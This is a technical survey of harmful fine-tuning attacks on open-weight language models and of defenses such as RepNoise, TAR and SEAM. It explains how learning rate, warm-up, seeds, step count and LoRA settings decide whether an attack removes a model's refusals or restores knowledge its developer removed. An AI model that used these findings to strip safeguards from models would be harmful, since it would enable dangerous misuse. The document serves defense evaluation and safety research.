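# How learning rate, step count, optimizer and adapter choice change the outcome of harmful fine-tuning attacks

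## The settings of a fine-tuning attack and what defenses claim

A harmful fine-tuning attack trains a language model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests or regains dangerous knowledge that its developer removed. The attacker needs only the model, a file of harmful questions with full answers, and ordinary fine-tuning software. Defenses are changes that a developer makes to a model before release so that such training fails, costs too much or ruins the model. Some of these defenses held in their inventors' tests but failed when other researchers changed an ordinary training setting, such as the length of the warm-up or the random seed. Interpreting these failures requires knowing what the settings do and what the inventors of a defense claim when they call a model resistant.

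### Refusals and how training undoes them

A developer who releases an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run and change a copy. Before release, the model usually goes through refusal training, in which developers fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals or use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that people prefer. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of further training can remove the effect. The other usual protections, such as moderation filters and monitoring, run on the developer's servers and don't protect copies on other machines. Closed models are also exposed if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

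The most likely reason is that refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove it. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with 10,000 harmful examples. Its score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.74. A copy that had first learned to refuse 10,000 unsafe questions ended at 0.76, so the extra safety training didn't help. They also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless inputs using only the model's internal activations. It did no better after an attack than before, and they conclude that the attack drew on information the model already had. This test shows only that the model can still recognize harmful text, not that it knows how to do harm. But Qi and colleagues reached a similar view from a different experiment. They took a model that Rosati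 and colleagues had treated with their own defense, RepNoise, which was meant to remove harmful material, and restored much of its harmful question-answering by training it on 100 harmless examples.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses by how they try to thwart the attacker. Anchoring defenses aim to keep the model from learning the harmful behavior at all. For example, RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise, and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) trains the model against simulated attacks. Self-destruction defenses let the harmful training go ahead but tie it to a collapse in general ability, so the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is too impaired to be useful.

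### One step of training

Write $\theta$ for the weights. The attack data consist of harmful requests with answers that fulfil them, and the loss measures how improbable the model finds those answers. Training lowers the loss a little at a time. At step $t$ the software takes a few examples, computes the gradient $g_t$ (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the other way:

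$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\, g_t$$

This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales how far the weights move. Each update is a step, the number of examples used to compute it is the batch size, and one pass over the attack dataset is an epoch.

Few attackers would use plain SGD on a language model. The original tests of RepNoise used Adam and those of TAR mostly its close relative AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

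$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. AdamW corrects for this by dividing the first average by $1-\beta_1^t$ and the second by $1-\beta_2^t$. With $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ as the corrected averages, the update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

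Usual values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, which shrinks all weights toward zero at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter left the base learning rate out of the decay term, but the form above multiplies both terms by the learning rate, following *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025).

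Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ changes how the learning rate sets the size of an update. On the first step the corrections cancel, so $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, which makes $\hat m_1/\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ plus or minus one. Leaving weight decay aside, every weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$, whether its gradient was 0.001 or 10. Under SGD with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, those two gradients would move the weight by 2×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁴. A learning rate that is sensible for one optimizer may therefore be far too small or far too large for the other.

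### Schedules, seeds and the number of steps

The subscript on $\eta_t$ is there because the learning rate usually changes during a run, and the rule for the change is the schedule. The simplest schedule is constant. A common alternative begins with a warm-up of $w$ steps, in which the rate climbs in a straight line from near zero to its peak, and then lets it fall along half a cosine wave until the last step $T$:

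$$\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\text{peak}}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-w)}{T-w}\right) \quad \text{for } t > w$$

Zloczower and colleagues used this shape, with 337 warm-up steps in a run of 3,375. At their highest peak rate, 10⁻⁴, the learning rate was only about 10⁻⁵ at step 34, reached its peak at step 337, and fell to half the peak near step 1,856. The average over the whole run is half the peak. Under AdamW without weight decay, a weight whose gradient never changed would move about 0.17 in such a run, and about 0.34 if the rate had stayed at its peak throughout. Two attacks with the same quoted learning rate can therefore differ by a factor of two in how far they can move a weight.

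The outcome of an attack also depends partly on chance. Training software normally shuffles the examples, and a number called the seed determines their order and any other random choices in the run. Two attacks that differ only in their seeds train on the same data in a different order and finish with somewhat different weights.

Papers often give the size of an attack in examples, while the weights move in steps. The conversion is

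$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on RepNoise, they trained for one epoch at batch size 4, which gives 250 steps with 1,000 examples and 2,500 with 10,000. The run of 3,375 steps used 9,000 examples, three epochs and a batch size of 8. The number of examples alone doesn't determine the number of steps, and this can matter when papers report different batch sizes. Rosati and colleagues give 8 as the batch size for their experiments, while Qi and colleagues list 4 for the same code. At batch size 8, the same data would give only 125 or 1,250 steps.

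### Training a small correction

Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight, and AdamW has to hold two extra numbers in memory for each of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction beside it:

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, often below 100, and it limits which changes the correction can make to $W$. Hu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A square matrix with 12,288 rows in that model holds about 151 million weights, while its correction at rank 4 holds 98,304 numbers, about 1/1,500 as many. The method cut memory use in training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the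 user can add the correction to $W$ and have an ordinary model again.

Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the first forward pass matches the released model's. Only $B$ changes on the first step, because the gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor. The constant $\alpha$ scales the whole correction. Under Adam, the entries of $B$ move by about $\eta$ per step whatever $\alpha$ is, and doubling $\alpha$ doubles the effect of each move on the model. Tuning $\alpha$ is therefore roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, as Hu and colleagues found. A learning rate reported for a LoRA attack is incomplete without $\alpha$ and $r$.

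A configuration is one complete choice of these settings. One configuration in the original tests of TAR was full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW at a constant learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, for 1,000 steps at batch size 64. Another used LoRA instead of full-parameter fine-tuning, with the other settings unchanged.

### What evaluators measure

To test a defense that protects refusals, evaluators send the attacked model harmful requests and have an automated judge rate each answer from 0 to 1. The harmfulness score is the mean of these ratings. Rosati and colleagues trained a small classifier as the judge, using about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which crowdworkers marked answers as safe or unsafe. The classifier's ratings correlated fairly well with those of a GPT-4-class judge (rank correlation 0.77) but hardly at all with those of OpenAI's content-moderation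 tool (0.17). Zloczower and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge, which rates how useful an answer is for the harmful request.

Scores from the two judges are not directly comparable. After a successful attack, an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat scores about 0.74 under the first judge, while the undefended Llama-3.1 that Zloczower and colleagues attacked scored 0.53 under the second. A defended model's score means little without the undefended model's score after the same attack, under the same judge. This comparison also shows when an attack is weak. With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, Rosati and colleagues raised even the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat's score to only 0.47.

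Defenses that remove knowledge need a different test, usually WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and the goal is for the model to stay near that level both before and after an attack. An attack can restore most of the lost accuracy without bringing the score near 100%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model behind the public TAR releases, a little over 60% on the biosecurity questions is already close to its score before the defense.

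An accuracy of 25%, which is chance on four-option questions, is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Evaluators commonly give the model the bare question and check which of the letters A to D it ranks as the most likely next token. Qi and colleagues instead put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and took the answers from its free text. An early version of the TAR model that scored at chance by the standard method then scored above 45% without any attack.

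Neither measure means much without a third that tests general ability. When Rosati and colleagues raised the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁴, the attack damaged the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat so badly that it no longer wrote fluent text. Its harmfulness score was 0.00, which on its own would make it the safest model in the experiment. The score can also be misleadingly high. A network with random weights and no earlier language training scored as high as 0.86 after they trained it on 10,000 harmful examples. It had learned to imitate the sound of harmful answers but could not give useful help.

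Evaluators therefore add a utility constraint, counting an attack only if the model keeps most of its ability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing models against such attacks, allows a relative loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge and reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a reasonably good proxy for other abilities. When an attack lowered a model's score on it by 10% or more, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following also fell by 10% or more in 79 to 89% of cases. For self-destruction defenses, the constraint is part of the claim, since their developers promise that an attacked model will not be both harmful and capable.

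### A claim about a range, a test at a point

Suppose that $C$ is a set of configurations, $h(c)$ the harmfulness score after an attack with configuration $c$, and $u(c)$ the model's general ability afterwards. The statement that a model resists fine-tuning then has this form:

$$\text{for every } c \text{ in } C: \quad h(c) \le \varphi \;\text{ or }\; u(c) < u_{\min}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the most harm the developer will accept, and $u_{\min}$ is the least ability that would make the model worth having. Each experiment tests one configuration $c$. If the attack succeeds, the claim is false, but if it fails, the claim is still untested at every other member of $C$. Even five values for each of seven settings (learning rate, schedule, steps, batch size, optimizer, adapter and seed) make 78,125 configurations.

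*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper from Rosati's group, distinguishes strong from weak resistance by the number of steps a defense withstands. Strong resistance means that harmfulness stays below the threshold however many steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance means that it stays below the threshold up to a stated number of steps, which the developer hopes is more than the attacker's budget allows. Qi and colleagues compare this kind of limited claim to the certification of safes, where a TL-15 rating means that the door will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Opening the door with explosives would not refute the rating. Similarly, a successful attack refutes a defense only if the attack's configuration lies inside the range that the defense's developers claimed, and much of the disagreement over particular results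 is about where that range ended.

Some defenses have been tested much more thoroughly than others across the range of attack settings they are reported to resist. Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise's resistance to harmful question-answering mainly at six combinations of three learning rates and two dataset sizes, and wrote that a thorough search could still defeat it. TAR's reported resistance for up to 5,000 steps is based on 28 attacks. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defense that kept harmful answers below 10% as training grew from 10 to 100 epochs, and that weakened markedly only once the learning rate reached 10⁻⁴. One series of tests varied only the number of epochs and the other only the learning rate, so they give little evidence about an attack that combines many epochs with a high learning rate.

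No finite number of runs can establish a claim about every configuration, so a developer who wants certainty would need a mathematical guarantee. A handful of failed attacks supports the general claim to the extent that neighboring configurations behave alike. Six tested configurations may be a good guide to the ones between them if harmfulness changes smoothly with the settings, but not if a different seed or 70 more steps of warm-up can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Past results give reason for caution. In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Stephen Casper and colleagues report that papers on defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best defenses at several hundred.

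*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends starting with the learning rate and the amount of training, since the other settings are harder to specify in advance. It recommends testing learning rates from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin the model.

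## Learning rate

An attacker can raise the learning rate, for example from 3×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻⁴, without needing more steps or more time on the same hardware. A defense that holds at one rate and fails at another therefore adds only the runs needed to find the rate that works. Representation noising (RepNoise) is a useful first case because Rosati and colleagues published both the learning rates at which it holds and some at which it fails.

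### How representation noising works

Each layer of a language model turns text into activations, which are lists of numbers that it passes to the next layer. If harmful text produces an orderly pattern in these numbers, an attacker can build on that pattern when training the model. RepNoise is designed to destroy the pattern in every layer before release.

The defender needs a set of harmful questions, each with one harmful answer and one safe answer. Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 such questions and trained for one epoch. Each training step computes three losses on a small batch.

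The stability loss is the ordinary training loss on the safe answers. Lowering it keeps the model fluent and keeps it refusing.

The ascent loss is the same quantity for the harmful answers, but training raises it, which makes those answers unlikely. The software computes it at each layer by feeding that layer's activations directly into the model's output stage, so harmful answers become unlikely throughout the network, not only at the last layer.

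Lowering the noise loss pushes the activations on harmful answers toward random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, here with mean 0 and variance 1). The loss measures the distance between the two with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is close to zero when two sets of samples look as if they came from the same distribution.

With the noise and ascent losses averaged over the layers, the whole objective is

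$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + b\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - a\,\log \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

Rosati and colleagues set $a = 1$ and $b = 0.001$. The logarithm keeps the ascent loss, which can grow very large, from outweighing the other two losses. The software also leaves the question out of the noise and ascent losses, because the model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

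The method needs both its noise loss and its ascent loss. A copy trained with only the stability and ascent losses changed mostly in its last layers, and an attack with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵ raised its harmfulness score to 0.70, close to the undefended model's 0.74. Training with noise but without ascent was worse than no defense. The weakest attack in the experiment raised that copy's score to 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. The early layers matter most to the defense, and when the first ten were frozen during defense training, the same weak attack reached 0.73.

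The defense changes where the attack starts. Harmful answers begin with a higher loss, and the model has less structure from which to rebuild them, so the weights probably have to move farther. The defense's objective does not include the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

### The original test

The main experiment attacked Llama-2-7B-chat at three learning rates and with two amounts of data, for one epoch each. The table gives the harmfulness scores after the attack. Both models scored 0.05 before it.

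| Learning rate | Examples | Undefended | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6×10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 6×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8×10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 8×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

This was the only defense in the comparison that kept the score low in all six attacks. Even a defense that assumes the defender controls the attacker's training failed in at least one. The successful defense had been trained on the same examples the attacks used, but scores were still between 0.08 and 0.12 when Rosati and colleagues trained it on 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 others.

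Rosati and colleagues found that learning rates below 3×10⁻⁵ did not make the undefended model harmful, and that rates around 5×10⁻⁴ often garbled its text. They picked three rates between these limits and described the choice as arbitrary. The highest, 8×10⁻⁵, is only about a sixth of the rate at which they saw garbled text.

RepNoise's defense settings were searched much more thoroughly than the attack settings. The defense grid had 630 combinations of loss weights, learning rate and epochs, while the main test used six attacks. The published search results are scores after one of those six attacks, at 8×10⁻⁵ with 10,000 examples. These scores depended heavily on the defense settings. When the defense was trained at 4×10⁻⁵ instead of 2×10⁻⁵, the model scored 0.74 after this attack, as if it had no defense. Part of RepNoise's success at 8×10⁻⁵ may therefore come from tuning against that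 attack. Qi and colleagues later broke the defense even at learning rates from the main test, 6×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵, by shuffling the attack data with different seeds.

### Too low, effective and destructive

An appendix to the RepNoise paper covers eight more learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁴. The undefended model scored 0.03 at 10⁻⁵, 0.14 at 2×10⁻⁵ and 0.72 at 4×10⁻⁵. Its score stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 from 5×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and its text broke down at 5×10⁻⁴.

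This suggests dividing learning rates into three ranges. With every other setting fixed, let $h(\eta)$ and $u(\eta)$ be the model's harmfulness and general ability after an attack at rate $\eta$, with $\varphi$ and $u_{\min}$ as the limits from the previous section. A rate is *too low* if $h(\eta) \le \varphi$ and $u(\eta) \ge u_{\min}$, *effective* if $h(\eta) > \varphi$ and $u(\eta) \ge u_{\min}$, and *destructive* if $u(\eta) < u_{\min}$, regardless of harmfulness. For the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat, the effective range begins between 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵ and ends between 10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴. Doubling the rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 4×10⁻⁵ changes the model from mostly refusing to mostly complying.

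In the same sweep, the model with RepNoise never scored above 0.16. But the sweep jumps from 10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴, and at least some of the rates that defeat the defense lie in that gap. Elsewhere in the appendix, Rosati and colleagues report that an attack with 10,000 examples at 3×10⁻⁴ reached 0.74, the same score as a successful attack on the undefended model. They add that in one-epoch attacks the defense held at all lower rates, and that rates above 8×10⁻⁴ ruined the model's text. The sweep, however, already recorded garbled text at 5×10⁻⁴, so the damage begins somewhere between 3×10⁻⁴ and 8×10⁻⁴, perhaps depending on the amount of data.

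RepNoise raised the lower end of the effective range by a factor of between 2.5 and 15, but some higher rates still worked. All three rates in the main test were effective against the undefended model and too low for the defended one. The usual control, attacking an undefended copy with the same settings, doesn't reveal this problem because the defended model has a different effective range. To find out whether any rate works against the defended model, an evaluator has to raise the learning rate until that model itself breaks down, in steps small enough not to skip the rates that work. The wider sweep of RepNoise went high enough, but it skipped the effective rates.

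Training for longer had a similar effect to raising the learning rate. With 10,000 examples, a second epoch broke the defense at rates of 8×10⁻⁵ and above. A rough way to compare the two failures is to estimate how far a weight could move during training. At batch size 8, one epoch is 1,250 steps, and with warm-up and cosine decay the average rate is half the peak. A weight whose gradient never changed could then move about 0.05 in one epoch at 8×10⁻⁵, 0.10 in two epochs at that rate, and 0.19 in one epoch at 3×10⁻⁴. The defense held at 0.05 and failed at 0.10 and 0.19, as expected if it mainly increases the distance the weights have to move. The fit is loose, though, because with another seed the defense withstood three epochs at 8×10⁻⁵.

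It is less certain how much ability the model kept after the attack at 3×10⁻⁴. Its harmfulness score of 0.74 does not establish that its answers were useful, because an untrained network reached 0.86 by imitation. Text quality broke down only at higher learning rates, which is the evidence that the attack was effective without destroying the model's abilities.

Some of RepNoise's best scores also come from damage to the model. In the wider sweep, the defended model scored 0.00 at 4×10⁻⁵ and 7×10⁻⁵ because its text was garbled, but at 5×10⁻⁵ it was fluent and scored 0.04. Rosati and colleagues also defended a larger Llama-2 and four small Qwen 1.5 models, and found that scores near zero often came from models whose output was incoherent. After an attack, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen answered a question about stealing corn with strings of words about corn. The attacker still fails in such a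 run, but the three ranges of a defended model may not follow one another in order, so a sweep with few values can easily misjudge where they lie.

Whether the attack at 3×10⁻⁴ refutes RepNoise depends on what its developers claimed. They disclosed the attack, in keeping with their warning about thorough searches. Qi and colleagues point out that the restriction to moderate learning rates shaped the evaluation but was not an explicit part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker may do. Adding it now would make the claim defensible but much less useful in practice. A safe's rating can assume a 15-minute limit because burglars have little time, but an attacker with the weights is free to use higher learning rates. By Rosati and colleagues' figures, one attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes on four graphics processors, which together rented for about 1.40 Canadian dollars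 an hour, so trying ten learning rates would cost less than 14 dollars.

### Making the attack destroy the model

A defense that can't prevent fine-tuning from making a model harmful might still ensure that the model is damaged in the process. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) takes this approach with SEAM, a self-destruction defense designed with high learning rates in mind. SEAM tries to extend the destructive range of learning rates down to the range that is too low for the attack to work, leaving no effective range between them.

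Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss $L_b$ on ordinary, harmless data. An attacker who takes one step of plain gradient descent on the harmful data changes the harmless loss by approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_a) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_a \cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the harmless loss falls too. If they point in opposite directions, the dot product is negative and each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. This damage is proportional to $\eta$. AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight, so the formula is only a guide to a real attack, but it explains why a higher learning rate should do more harm to the attacker's own model.

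SEAM creates this opposition by training the model to lower the cosine of the angle between $g_a$ and $g_b$. It also uses two other loss terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The other trains the model on refusals, which preserves its ability. Computing the exact gradient of the cosine would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by changing the weights slightly and measuring how the two gradients change. The defense takes 500 training steps, with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples.

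The attacks fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates with 20 seeds each. Harmfulness was scored much as in Rosati and colleagues' work. Ability is the average accuracy on four standard tests, where random guessing scores roughly 25%.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
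| 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.47 | 51.7% | 0.03 | 47.9% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.78 | 50.6% | 0.03 | 42.7% |
| 8×10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 49.7% | 0.06 | 39.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.79 | 49.8% | 0.00 | 25.8% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 0.80 | 50.2% | 0.00 | 26.6% |

The undefended model loses almost no ability at any of these rates. The SEAM model's ability declines steadily and then collapses between 8×10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, where its answers turn into strings of common words and punctuation. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 0.10 while its ability stays above 30%. None of the five rates compromised the SEAM model. The sweep continued well into the range of rates that destroy the model's ability, which the main test of RepNoise did not.

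In a side experiment, they trained a version of SEAM with a hundredth of the usual weight on the cosine term. After an attack at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, its harmfulness score was 0.03, no worse than the full version's, and it kept more of its ability. After an attack at 10⁻⁴, its harmfulness score was 0.68 and its ability was 47.3%. An evaluator who stopped at 5×10⁻⁵ would have preferred this version, even though it fails at the higher rate.

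An attacker could instead try to avoid the collapse by using a very low rate and many steps. Wang and colleagues tested this with rates of 10⁻⁶ and 5×10⁻⁶ for 2,500 to 50,000 steps. Ability depended mostly on the product of learning rate and steps. Three of their attacks share the product 0.0125: 250 steps at 5×10⁻⁵, 2,500 at 5×10⁻⁶ and 12,500 at 10⁻⁶. They left the model with an ability of 42.7%, 40.5% and 39.2% respectively. Going slowly therefore doesn't avoid the damage, as the formula would suggest. But the two slow attacks ended with harmfulness at 0.097 and 0.099, just under the limit of 0.10. At 5×10⁻⁶, the next longest test had five times as many steps and ruined the model. No test covered the lengths in between, where harmfulness might well pass the limit before ability collapses.

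On other models and other data, three attacks on SEAM used learning rates that were effective by Wang and colleagues' own definition. Llama-3.1-8B with SEAM reached a harmfulness of 0.13 at 5×10⁻⁵, with ability at 35.5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.18 at 10⁻⁴, with ability at 40.4%, although it scored 0.07 at 8×10⁻⁵ and zero at 2×10⁻⁴. In the third case, they trained the defense on seven categories of harm and attacked Llama-2 with the other seven. At 2×10⁻⁵, the lowest rate, harmfulness rose to 0.12 and ability was almost intact at 49.7%. SEAM still gave considerable protection, because all three scores are well below those of the undefended models after the same attacks, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.78. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is the most worrying because the attack failed at the nearest tested rates on either side, and harmfulness could peak higher at an untested rate between them.

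An attacker can also reduce the damage by training on harmless examples at the same time. Wang and colleagues added a harmless-data term to the attack at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. As they increased its weight, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.09, again just short of the limit, and ability rose from 42.7% to 44.6%. They ran this attack only at that learning rate, so the results don't show how it would perform at higher or lower rates.

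Self-destruction is also a limited deterrent, because an attacker doesn't need to repair a collapsed model. Wang and colleagues tried to repair one with 10,000 examples and 50 epochs of further training, and its ability rose from 24.5% to 25.8% at best. But an attacker can load a fresh copy of the released weights and choose a lower learning rate, so they lose only one run. Self-destruction therefore protects a model only if every learning rate is either too low for the attack to work or high enough to destroy the model, which is the same condition that RepNoise failed to meet.

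### Later tests of self-destruction

Tests by other groups are less favorable to this kind of defense. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a different dataset. After fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 73.4% of test prompts, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. These results don't contradict the table above, which covers a different model and training set, but they suggest that the defense is hard to transfer.

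CTRAP, another self-destruction defense, is meant to make a model repeat fixed, meaningless text after harmful training. Zloczower and colleagues tested a long attack on a model with CTRAP at three learning rates. At the highest rate, the model's harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while its ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. The model did not collapse as intended, and the attacker ended up with a somewhat weaker model that complied with harmful requests.

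Hossain and colleagues tested SDD (Self-Degraded Defense), which tries to lower the quality of a model's answers as harmful training proceeds. For each attack on each model, they ran an automated search over 40 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, and kept the most harmful result that met their utility constraint. Averaged over the malicious attacks, harmfulness for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with SDD was within 0.04 of the undefended models' average. Without the constraint, such a search can end in the destructive range. When full-parameter fine-tuning was applied to the undefended Qwen3-8B, the most harmful resulting model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

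## Warm-up and learning-rate schedule

RepNoise failed when attackers trained at higher learning rates or for more epochs. TAR, which is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, failed reliably when attackers changed only the learning-rate schedule and kept the same data, peak learning rate and number of steps. The new schedule started more gently and could move the weights only about half as far as the original schedule.

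### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) built TAR in two stages and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The biosecurity version uses passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. The forget set contains 7,558 passages on cellular biology, which stand in for the dangerous knowledge. The retain set contains 42,426 other biology passages, plus general instruction data.

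The first stage, Random Mapping, scrambles the model's activations on the forget set. The software assigns every token (a word or part of a word) a fixed random vector $r$. Training then turns the model's activations $h$ for that token toward $r$ in every layer by lowering

$$\ell_{\text{map}} = 1 - \frac{|h \cdot r|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

which reaches zero when $h$ and $r$ lie along the same line. Ordinary training on the retain set runs alongside to preserve other abilities. Random Mapping lowers accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to chance. But it offers little protection by itself, because fine-tuning attacks bring accuracy back to 59.4% on average.

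The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the software runs a 64-step attack on the current model, checks how well the attacked model predicts held-out forget text, and uses the result to update the weights from before the attack. Write $\theta' = \text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; 4\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

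The retain loss keeps the model fluent on harmless text and holds its activations near their earlier values. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions. Entropy is highest when a model assigns equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so the training favors weights that produce random guesses after an attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tried raising the attacker's training loss directly. The loss then exploded in the first few steps of a simulated attack but stayed low in the later ones, so the attacker soon recovered. When they raised entropy instead, the simulated attacks eventually made no progress at any of their 64 steps.

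An exact gradient for this objective would have to account for how a small change in the starting weights changes the whole attack. If the attack adds a total displacement $\delta(\theta)$ to the weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = \Big(I + \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

For a single step of plain gradient descent, $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ is $-\eta H$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Carrying such terms through 64 steps for eight billion weights is impractical, so TAR treats $\delta$ as a constant, which leaves only the identity matrix $I$ in the bracket. The software computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it unchanged to the original ones. This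 first-order approximation drops every term that involves curvature, so if TAR makes a model unstable to train, the instability is a by-product.

All six simulated biosecurity attacks used AdamW at batch size 64, with a constant learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ or 4×10⁻⁵ and no warm-up, so the model never trained against an attack that began with small steps.

The 2024 paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but only two of its 28 biosecurity attacks ran that long. The others ran for 1,000 steps, and none had a warm-up longer than 30 steps. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped improving after step 200. The same attack on a model with an older unlearning method, LLMU, took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where the knowledge usually returns. In the conference version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) narrowed the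 claim to hundreds of steps and cut the standard attack to 500. In both versions, the protection lowered the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside biology from 67% to 55%.

### A gentler start

Qi and colleagues attacked the public biosecurity release with four of the original configurations and two of their own. All six ran AdamW for 1,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵.

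| Configuration | Training text | Schedule | Batch size | Method | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | Forget set | Constant | 32 | Full-parameter | 4.4×10¹⁷ |
| Original 2 | Forget set | Constant | 64 | Full-parameter | 8.9×10¹⁷ |
| Original 3 | Forget set | 30 warm-up steps, then constant | 64 | Full-parameter | 8.8×10¹⁷ |
| Original 4 | Forget set | Constant | 64 | LoRA | 7.1×10¹⁷ |
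| New 1 | Forget set | 100 warm-up steps, then cosine decay | 64 | Full-parameter | 8.8×10¹⁷ |
| New 2 | Retain set | 100 warm-up steps, then cosine decay | 64 | Full-parameter | 2.5×10¹⁸ |

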